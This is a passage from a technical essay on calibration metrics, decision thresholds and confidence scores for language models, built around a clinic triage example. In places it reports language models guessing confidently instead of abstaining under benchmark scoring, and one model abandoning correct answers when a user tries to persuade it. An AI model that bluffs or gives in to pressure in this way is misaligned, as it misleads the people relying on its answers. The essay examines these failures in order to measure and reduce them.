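The specific test has a much better Brier score, but at this threshold it is worse than treating everyone. The scores in the table treat each result as a probability of 0 or 1. Using the tests' predictive values instead narrows the gap to 0.139 against 0.117, but the specific test still scores better. In the same setting, a model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it, but a higher net benefit.

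*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) repeats an example with a single patient whose true risk is 10%. The expected Brier score is 0.100 for a prediction of 0 and 0.1125 for a prediction of 25%. At the clinic's threshold of 0.05, the first prediction would leave the patient waiting, at an expected cost of 1.9 units, and the second would lead to a callback, at an expected cost of 0.9. Neither prediction scores better than the true probability, so the Brier score is still proper, but it can favor the more costly of two wrong predictions.

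Flores and colleagues trace the trouble to the range of costs involved. Apart from a factor of two, the Brier score is regret averaged evenly over every relative cost c from 0 to 1. Half of that range consists of cases where a needless callback costs more than a missed emergency, which nobody at the clinic believes. They therefore average only over a plausible range from a to b. Let clip(x) be x moved to the nearest point between a and b. Then

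average regret = {E[(Y − clip(S))²] − E[(Y − clip(Y))²]} / 2(b − a).

The published formula omits the 2, but this doesn't change how models rank. Suppose the clinic's doctors agree only that a miss is between 9 and 49 times as bad as a needless callback, which puts the threshold between 0.02 and 0.10. Recalibration reduces model C's average regret over that range by 15%, from 0.0150 to 0.0128, but reduces its ordinary Brier score by only 4%.

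The choice of score can change which model ranks best. Guidelines on preventive drugs for breast cancer recommend treatment above a risk of either 1.66% or 3%. On data from a screening consortium, Flores and colleagues trained a decision-tree model with an internal threshold of 2%. Its Brier score was 0.0415, worse than the 0.0263 of each of three alternatives. But over the range from 1.66% to 3%, its bounded Brier score was better, at 18% lower than theirs. Flores and colleagues also reran the scenarios of Assel and colleagues and found that the bounded scores gave a similar ranking of the tests to net benefit.

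That settles most of the dispute. If the clinic's doctors agree on one cost ratio, they can use net benefit at a threshold of 0.05. If they can agree only on a range, a bounded score gives an average with a clear meaning. Flores and colleagues prefer this score to averaging net benefit, which fixes the value of a true positive even when patients disagree about the burden of treatment.

### What a small calibration error guarantees

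The clinic knows its cost ratio and can measure the avoidable cost directly. A vendor that sells one model to many clinics needs a guarantee that covers all their ratios. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that ECE provides one. If the costs of the two errors sum to 1, acting on the stated scores costs at most ECE more per case than the best possible rule based on the same scores. For model C that limit is 0.012 per message, which in the clinic's units is 2,400 over 10,000 messages. The actual avoidable cost is 600 units.

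The limit is loose because ECE includes errors that change no decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. It actually rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively. ECE is 0.20, but anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or higher still makes the right choice. The paper proposes the calibration decision loss, the most that calibrating the scores could improve any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, and proves that it lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. In model C, no threshold falls inside both gaps, so the worst case for a yes-or-no decision is a threshold just above 0.02 or just below 0.80. The avoidable regret is then 0.006, half of ECE.

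Some other calibration measures can be close to zero even when the forecasts lead to bad decisions. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) imagine a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. As with the earlier scores of 0.499 and 0.501, the distance to calibration is tiny (about 0.0001), but a person who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

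The ECE of about 0.50 and the AUROC of zero both show the fault here. The person could gain one point per day, twice the ECE, by doing the opposite of what the forecast implies. Hartline and colleagues omit this factor of two from their upper limit on calibration decision loss, but their own example contradicts that limit. Their remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts, which here would make the person right about half the time, as good as a constant forecast of 50%. In general, noise reduces both ECE and calibration decision loss to roughly the square root of the distance to calibration.

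### Guarantees that a test set can support

Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if a finite sample can estimate it reliably and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable without assumptions about how observed frequencies vary with the score. The distance to calibration is testable but not actionable. Their alternative, the cutoff calibration error, looks at every range of scores I and takes the largest total discrepancy,

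max over I of |E[(Y − S) × 1(S in I)]|.

This error is 0.006 for model C and about 0.25 for the umbrella forecaster. The loss from acting on the scores is higher than the loss from the best rule under which a higher score never makes action less likely, but by at most twice this error. That restriction on the rules seems reasonable for a clinic, which would be unlikely to call back patients scored 0.10 and leave those scored 0.30 waiting. Rossellini and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this error for isotonic regression, and give an example where Platt scaling fails to control the error no matter how much data it has.

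*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible result for calibration decision loss. This loss can be estimated from a finite sample if we consider only corrections that rise with the score, but not in general, or even if we consider only smooth corrections. The paper also shows that isotonic regression performs nearly as well as the best rising correction for all the decisions it considers at once, so one recalibrated model could serve clinics with different cost ratios.

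Soft-binned calibration decision loss, the new measure from Bairaktari and colleagues, covers corrections of every shape. This is difficult to guarantee because, when every score in a sample is different, a rule chosen in hindsight can match each score to its own outcome and make even perfect scores look bad. The measure therefore first rounds each score at random to a nearby point on a grid, and its guarantee holds for people who act on the rounded scores. The estimation error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the sample size. For 10,000 messages, 1/√n is 0.01, more than three times the clinic's avoidable regret of 0.003.

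In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) propose rankECE, which uses neither bins nor grids. It sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error Y − S by its neighbour's, and averages the products. If the scores are right, positive and negative products cancel. If the scores are too low or too high in some region, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the squared version of ECE. Without assumptions, the guaranteed margin of error is about 0.03 for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence. The real margin is probably much smaller, but the guarantee is of no use to the clinic because 0.03 is far larger than model C's squared error of 0.00126.

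A clinic with a fixed threshold can make a simpler check by comparing the predicted and observed counts of urgent messages on each side of it. Model C's stated scores predict 60 urgent messages among the 9,000 left waiting and 440 among those called back, but the actual counts are 120 and 380. Scores that pass this check for every action are decision calibrated. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove that acting on such scores as if they were correct is the best policy for someone guarding against the worst case. The result also covers forecasts with many possible outcomes, where full calibration would need impractical amounts of data. Someone with labelled data may still find a better rule, because errors on the same side of the threshold can cancel out in the counts.

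### Limited capacity

After recalibration, the threshold of 0.05 means calling back 2,000 of the 10,000 patients. If the nurses can manage only 1,000 calls, the clinic should rank the messages by score and call the top 1,000. These are again the 0.20 and 0.80 groups, and the total loss is 2,900 units. Each extra call to the next group would reduce the loss by 0.08 × 19 − 0.92 = 0.60 units on average, which the clinic can use to decide whether to hire another nurse. With capacity for 3,000 calls, the clinic should still stop at 2,000, because the remaining messages are below the threshold.

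When a budget fixes the number of calls at K, ranking measures are appropriate. Flores and colleagues show that precision and sensitivity among the top K, and net benefit at K, rank models in the same order. They suggest AUROC if K is unknown or varies.

Overall miscalibration does no harm here as long as the ranking is right, but miscalibration that differs between groups does. Among the messages scored 0.20, those from second-language patients were urgent much more often than the rest. If the nurses could make only 700 calls, they could reach half of the 0.20 group, and they couldn't tell from the scores that they should call the second-language patients first.

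### Deferring to a person

So far each message has had two possible outcomes, a callback or the queue. Deferral adds a third, in which a nurse reads the message and the patient's record before deciding. Suppose this check has a loss of 0.5 units and is always right. Deferring then has a lower expected loss than leaving the message in the queue when 19p > 0.5, and a lower expected loss than an immediate callback when 1 − p > 0.5. The clinic should therefore defer messages with p between about 0.026 and 0.50.

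With model C's recalibrated scores, nurses would check the 1,600 messages scored 0.08 or 0.20, at a cost of 800 units. Needless callbacks to the 0.65 group would add 140 units, and misses in the lowest group would add 760. The total would be 1,700, compared with 2,300 without deferral. With the stated scores, the 0.02 group falls just below the deferral band and goes unread, so deferral saves only 180 units, reducing the total from 2,900 to 2,720.

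The band depends heavily on the quality of the check. If nurses overlook one in ten of the urgent messages they read, a check costs 0.5 + 1.9p and the band shrinks to between 0.029 and 0.17. The clinic should then call back the 0.20 group directly. If a perfect check cost 0.95 units or more, deferral would never reduce the expected cost.

A nurse may also know things the model doesn't, such as that a patient had surgery last week, and applying the threshold mechanically would ignore that knowledge. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a score can be calibrated given the model's inputs and still be wrong given everything the person knows. The same reasoning about the consequences of errors applies to abstention by language models, once they have usable confidence scores.

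### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In the common version that Hullman and colleagues describe, developers score each case in a calibration set as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. They then find the threshold that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than that threshold. The guarantee holds for any model if new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A change in the clinic's messages can break that condition.

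The 95% is an average over all messages, which is a serious limitation when urgent ones are rare. A method that labelled every message "not urgent" would meet the target and miss all 500 urgent messages. The procedure above, applied to model C's recalibrated scores, gives every message a single label and still marks 240 of the 500 urgent ones "not urgent", as a threshold of 0.50 would.

Raising the coverage target to 99% puts both labels in the set for the 2,000 messages scored 0.08, 0.20 or 0.65. The clinic could send all of these to a nurse, but the set does not distinguish a message with an 8% chance of being urgent from one with a 65% chance. The method also does not relate the 99% target to how serious it is to miss an urgent message. Some versions guarantee coverage within chosen groups of patients, but they need more data.

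For a yes-or-no decision with known costs, a calibrated score is therefore more useful than a prediction set. Sets make more sense when there are many possible answers. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. A short list can remind the doctor of a dangerous condition or narrow the search, and estimating reliable probabilities for dozens of conditions may take more data than anyone has. The doctor still has to decide which condition on the list to act on.

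## Getting usable confidence from language models

A threshold is useful only if each case comes with a probability, but a language model normally returns text. Suppose the clinic adds a language model that answers routine questions about appointments and prescriptions. The software sends a reply to the patient if the probability that it is correct is high enough. Otherwise, a receptionist answers. The team can estimate that probability in several ways, but the estimates from all of them usually need correcting before anyone can set a threshold.

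### Four sources of a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product

p(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token T | all earlier tokens).

Multiplying token probabilities gives a long reply a low score even when every token is likely. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, so analysts often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which gives back 0.95. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. But it measures how likely the wording is, and a correct fact can have many wordings that split the probability. In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own reply, asks whether the reply is true, and uses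 the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

Stated confidence is simpler. The prompt asks the model to add a number, such as 0.80, for the chance that its answer is right.

A third method is to ask the same question several times with random sampling and measure agreement. If seven of ten replies give Tuesday as the collection day, the score for Tuesday is 0.70. Software has to group the replies by meaning first, so that "the 14th" and "next Tuesday" can count as one answer. Semantic entropy, a related score, measures how widely the replies spread over the groups. Neither score can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

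Finally, a team can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) to predict whether the reply is correct.

| Source | What the team needs | Extra cost per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them, or its own copy of the model | Almost none |
| P(True) | The same | One short call |
| Stated confidence | Any API | A few tokens |
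| Agreement among ten samples | Any API that allows random sampling | Nine more replies, plus the grouping |
| Probe | A copy of the model with readable activations, and labelled replies for training | Almost none after training |

Token probabilities are harder to get than the table suggests. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, planned to compare them with stated confidence, but could not obtain usable ones from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models. They also found that when a model reasons in writing before answering and has written "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, however doubtful the reasoning. A team that uses a reasoning model through an API may therefore have only stated confidence and agreement. In the same study, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token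 probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models.

### Too sure on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

For the main part of that study, Michael and colleagues preregistered their plan and tested the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five sets covered trivia, science, logic puzzles, reading comprehension and checking ready-made answers, about half of which were false. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where accuracy was 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on science and reading comprehension.

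The researchers dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. This may have removed some of the cases where the models were least certain.

Differences between question sets could have causes other than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built the sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r, it is

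P = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where S_i is the chance of living to age i, given the age already reached, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The test therefore compares each stated probability with a known one, without the noise of right-or-wrong outcomes.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Psychologists have long found this "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises whenever a change in difficulty affects confidence less than accuracy.

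Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. Across questions, the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for reasoning models, and such rounding leaves a team few distinct values at which to set a threshold.

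LifeEval is unusual because a model can work out the answer from population statistics it may have seen in training. Reasoning models do much worse when the uncertainty is about their own work. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) sampled ten answers per question from three small open models on mathematics problems. The stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, had an ECE of 0.34 on mathematics and 0.47 on general questions. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results show what can go wrong but are weak evidence of how often it happens in the best models.

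At the clinic, underconfidence on the many questions about opening hours could cancel out overconfidence on the few about drug interactions in a single diagram, so the team should draw a separate reliability diagram for each type of question.

### When the wording or the conversation changes

A confidence score should stay the same when only the wording changes and fall when the answer is less likely to be right. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of obtaining confidence on 11 models. They reworded the instructions in ten ways while keeping the question fixed, and separately sampled ten answers to each question. Most scores barely changed when the instructions were reworded or when two answers had the same meaning, but they also barely changed when the answers had different meanings.

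The paper measures sensitivity as the gap in confidence between answers with different meanings, minus the gap between equivalent answers. Sensitivity for stated confidence was 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on questions about obscure facts. It was zero for one probe, which reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model has produced an answer. That probe was still among the better calibrated methods, with an ECE of 0.06 on the science questions and 0.08 on the obscure facts.

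A simulation in the same paper shows how this can happen. A score based only on the difficulty of the question had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score could help the clinic decide which questions to pass to a receptionist, but not which of two replies to send. Low sensitivity is not always a fault, since two different wrong answers both deserve low confidence. Xia and colleagues left out agreement among samples because their measures depend on repeated sampling.

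A more serious problem is that calibration can get worse during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. On three datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its token probabilities rose by 0.10 to 0.20, in the worst case from 0.06 to 0.26. The model abandoned correct answers much more often than it corrected wrong ones. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer changed from right to wrong.

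The error in stated confidence also rose, from 0.22 to 0.42 on trivia questions. Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe on multi-turn conversations, which kept the second-turn error between 0.02 and 0.06 for the same model. This method requires access to activations and labelled conversations, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A clinic that uses a hosted model could take the simpler approach of passing the conversation to a receptionist as soon as a patient disputes an answer.

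### How post-training damages calibration

Language model training has two main stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The usual objective is log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each token its true probability. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people prefer or that pass a check. These rewards usually do not depend on whether the model's probabilities are right. If people prefer replies that sound sure, training may even favour overconfidence.

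According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training makes their calibration worse even as it improves accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented this loss of calibration.

Newer evidence extends this to free-text answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families and found the post-trained versions worse calibrated in each. In Olmo 2, whose checkpoints are public, every stage of post-training worsened calibration. The paper proposes letting the post-trained model write the answer, then using the base model's average token probability for that answer as the confidence. The table gives ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions.

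| Source of the score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| P(True) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Base model's probabilities | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Temperature scaling with labelled answers | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Using the base model helps a good deal, but it requires a second pass through a model of the same size. Tan and colleagues therefore also trained a small linear map that approximates the base model's internal state with almost no extra computation, and it did nearly as well on these two sets. The main advantage of both methods is that they need no labelled answers. Where labels existed, ordinary temperature scaling had a lower ECE than either method in 12 of 15 comparisons. A clinic that can label a few hundred replies is probably better off with recalibration.

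Another approach changes the reward. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. One method that Wang and colleagues tested uses

reward = z − (c − z)².

A wrong answer stated with 0.90 confidence loses 0.81, while one stated with 0.20 confidence loses 0.04. This squared penalty is the Brier score for one answer, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability p of being right. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model can't increase its expected reward by giving worse answers that are easier to predict.

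In practice, the model can learn only from the confidences it states during training. If it almost always states 0.90 or more, training rarely rewards a well-judged 0.30. Wang and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share of correct answers and that answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.70 for a right answer and 0.20 for a wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples at each target value. The results for Qwen3-8B follow.

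| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general questions | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| The same, after the added stage | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Accuracy stayed about the same. The training problems were all mathematical, so the general questions test how far the gain carries over. An ECE of 0.18 is a large improvement on 0.47 but still too high to use the stated confidence levels directly.

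### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put much of the blame for hallucination on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 1% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.01, compared with zero for abstaining, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gives partial credit.

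Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with zero for abstaining. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a target of two-thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points, so the model should give it. At 60% it is worth 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, and abstaining is better. This is the same calculation that set the clinic's callback threshold, with the loss from an error measured against the gain from a correct answer.

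Penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model has higher accuracy, 64% to 60%. But with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the first scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious a mistake is, and a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. A long reply may contain several claims, some of them false. The best penalty depends on the harm errors would cause in a particular application, so the choice of t for a general benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. They respond that stating the target at least gives every model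 the rule in advance. A clinic can choose t better than a benchmark designer can, because it can base the choice on the consequences of errors in its own work.

The paper supports its account of post-training with a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment shows that changing the scores would produce models that guess less. Telling a model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident also works only if the model can judge its own confidence accurately. LifeEval suggests that many models would answer too often on hard questions.

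### How often leading models guess

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Artificial Analysis reported that, at the benchmark's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

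Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the total of its wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rates below come from that page and from two of the company's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

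| Model and setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

Strong models differ a great deal, and the effort setting may matter too. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, as the very small LFM3-1.7B does, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate can also change quickly between versions. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

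The benchmark's main score combines knowledge and guessing. It appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.50. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, a guessing rate of around 57%. At t = 0.90, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, and the same answers would score 79 − 12 × 9 = −29. A hypothetical model with 55% accuracy and a guessing rate of 4% would score about 53 under the present rule and 39 under the stricter one. The best model for a team therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. These calculations do not predict how Fable would score on a test that stated the penalty, because it might well abstain more often.

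The guessing rate can't replace a calibration result, because it doesn't show whether answers scored 0.90 are correct 90% of the time. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. It does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so a team choosing one of those should check for calibration results in its system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Even a published result would apply to the developer's test questions and prompt, so the team would still need to run its own test.

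### Routing doubtful answers to people

The clinic should begin with the loss from each outcome. Suppose a receptionist's answer takes 1 unit of time and is always right, and a wrong reply to a patient is as bad as losing 10 units. If the model's reply has probability p of being right, sending it has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), which is below 1 only when p is above 0.90.

Next, the team chooses a confidence signal that its model can supply. Stated confidence is the natural first choice because it is cheap and works with any API. If it doesn't separate right replies from wrong ones well, the team can try measuring agreement among repeated samples on the same test questions and check whether the improvement justifies roughly ten times the cost. The team should test with the prompt, effort setting and model version that the clinic will use, since the score applies only to that combination.

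The team then collects real questions, has staff mark the model's replies as right or wrong, and compares the marks with the scores. Suppose the results for 1,000 questions are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Replies | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 558 | 93% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 90 | 60% |

If the clinic trusted the scores and sent every reply scored 0.90 or above, 92 of the 850 replies would be wrong. The errors would cost 920 units and the receptionists 150, for a total of 1,070. Receptionists could answer all 1,000 questions for 1,000 units, so the clinic would be better off without the model. If the clinic used the observed accuracies instead, it would send only the first group. The 42 errors would cost 420 units and the receptionists 400, for a total of 820.

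The saving depends on the first group's accuracy being above 90%. With 558 correct out of 600, the 95% interval is 91% to 95%, which is just high enough. With 93 correct out of 100, it would be 86% to 97%, and the clinic could not be sure that sending those replies saved anything. As with any recalibration, the team should confirm the result on questions it did not use to choose the threshold. It should also separately check any type of question where a mistake would cost much more than 10 units, or send all such questions to a person.

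Once the system is running, staff see the replies that the model was unsure of, but nobody routinely sees the confident mistakes. The clinic therefore needs to check the accuracy of a random sample of the replies that went straight to patients. It also needs to repeat the whole test when the vendor updates the model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly at one stage of its training and wrongly at another. Confidence methods that worked well over the full set of questions did noticeably worse on these. For one model, agreement among answers had an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions but 0.760 on those where knowledge had changed. The AUROC of an estimator trained on the same versions being tested fell from 0.890 to 0.825.

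Some teams use a second model to judge the first one's output, either to approve replies or to compare two candidates. The judge is a classifier, and its errors distort the results. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct replies and 40% of wrong ones. If model X is right 80% of the time and model Y 90%, the judge will accept 84% of X's replies and 89.5% of Y's, so a 10-point gap in accuracy appears as 5.5 points. If the judge instead accepts 70% of X's wrong replies but still 40% of Y's, X's acceptance rate rises to 90%, above Y's, even though X is less accurate.

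The remedy is to have people mark a random sample of replies from each model under comparison, including replies the judge accepted. The two acceptance rates then allow the team to work back to the true accuracy,

true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong replies accepted) / (share of correct replies accepted − share of wrong replies accepted).

For X, with the first set of rates, this gives (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80. If the judge gives a confidence score, the team can test it the same way as the clinic's, counting a verdict as correct when the human marker agrees. The team can then pass low-confidence verdicts to a person. The prompt should present every reply in the same form and never as the judge's own work. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer shown as their own output than in the same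 answer from a user.

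## Testing whether small input changes alter the output

The clinic's test messages are a small sample of the ways patients could write the same thing. A patient who types "chets pain" needs the same response as one who types "chest pain", but a model with good accuracy and calibrated scores could still treat the two messages differently. The clinic can check this by applying perturbations to messages it already has. These are small changes that should either leave the correct output unchanged or move it in a known direction.

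### Choosing the changes

The most informative perturbations are changes that occur in use. The clinic's patients make typing errors, omit punctuation, abbreviate drug names and dictate messages to their phones. A team can read a few hundred real messages to count how often each of these occurs and exclude changes that patients never make.

An adversary looks for a change that causes an error. For example, a patient who has learned that certain words bring a same-day call might add them to a request for a repeat prescription. Spam filters and fraud detectors face deliberate changes every day, so they need far more testing against them than the clinic's model does.

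Some small edits should change the output. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" can turn a routine message into an urgent one, so a model that ignored every small edit would be dangerous. The team therefore has to write down the expected effect of each change before running the test.

| Change to a message | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|
| "chest pain" becomes "chets pain" | None |
| "Hi" becomes "Good morning" | None |
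| "5 mg" becomes "five mg" | None |
| The patient adds "and now I can't breathe" | It must not fall |
| "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain" | It must rise |
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | A nurse has to decide |

### Testing without new labels

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. The clinic's oracle is a nurse who reads and labels each message, which takes time. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the oracle problem as the difficulty of testing a system when the right output is unknown, ambiguous or would take too many resources to obtain.

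Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, reduces the problem by comparing a model's outputs with each other. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

R_i(x_1, …, x_n) ⇒ R_o(f(x_1), …, f(x_n)).

If the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. For example, if two messages differ only in their greeting, the model must give both the same label. If it doesn't, at least one of the labels is wrong, and the clinic knows this without asking a nurse. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a tester can define a relation once and apply it to any number of unlabelled inputs.

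Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, in more than 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The datasets also had labels, so the researchers could see what each kind of testing missed. In about 11% of the tests, the model's original answer was right but the relation failed, which an ordinary test on the original inputs would not have revealed. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, typically because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. The original answer was wrong and the relation failed in only about 10%. Metamorphic testing therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the errors that the labels exposed, so the clinic still needs its labelled messages.

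*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) built on this idea with CheckList, a method for testing language software that uses three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The tester tries each type on a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events.

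The researchers applied CheckList to commercial services that classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the share of cases that each service failed in November 2019.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Invariance | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should change nothing | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
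| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" should not make a text more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

All three services failed at least 90% of cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the negation comes at the end. Research models had similar faults that benchmark accuracy did not show. BERT, a language model from 2018, was 91.5% accurate on benchmark sentences with a negation, but failed 84.8% of the cases where the negation came at the end.

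These services are now seven years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The evidence for the method remains more relevant. The Microsoft team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about, even though its service had already gone through many rounds of testing and customer feedback. In a separate experiment, six people who used CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs in two hours, compared with 2.2 for six people without them.

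### Counting the outputs that change

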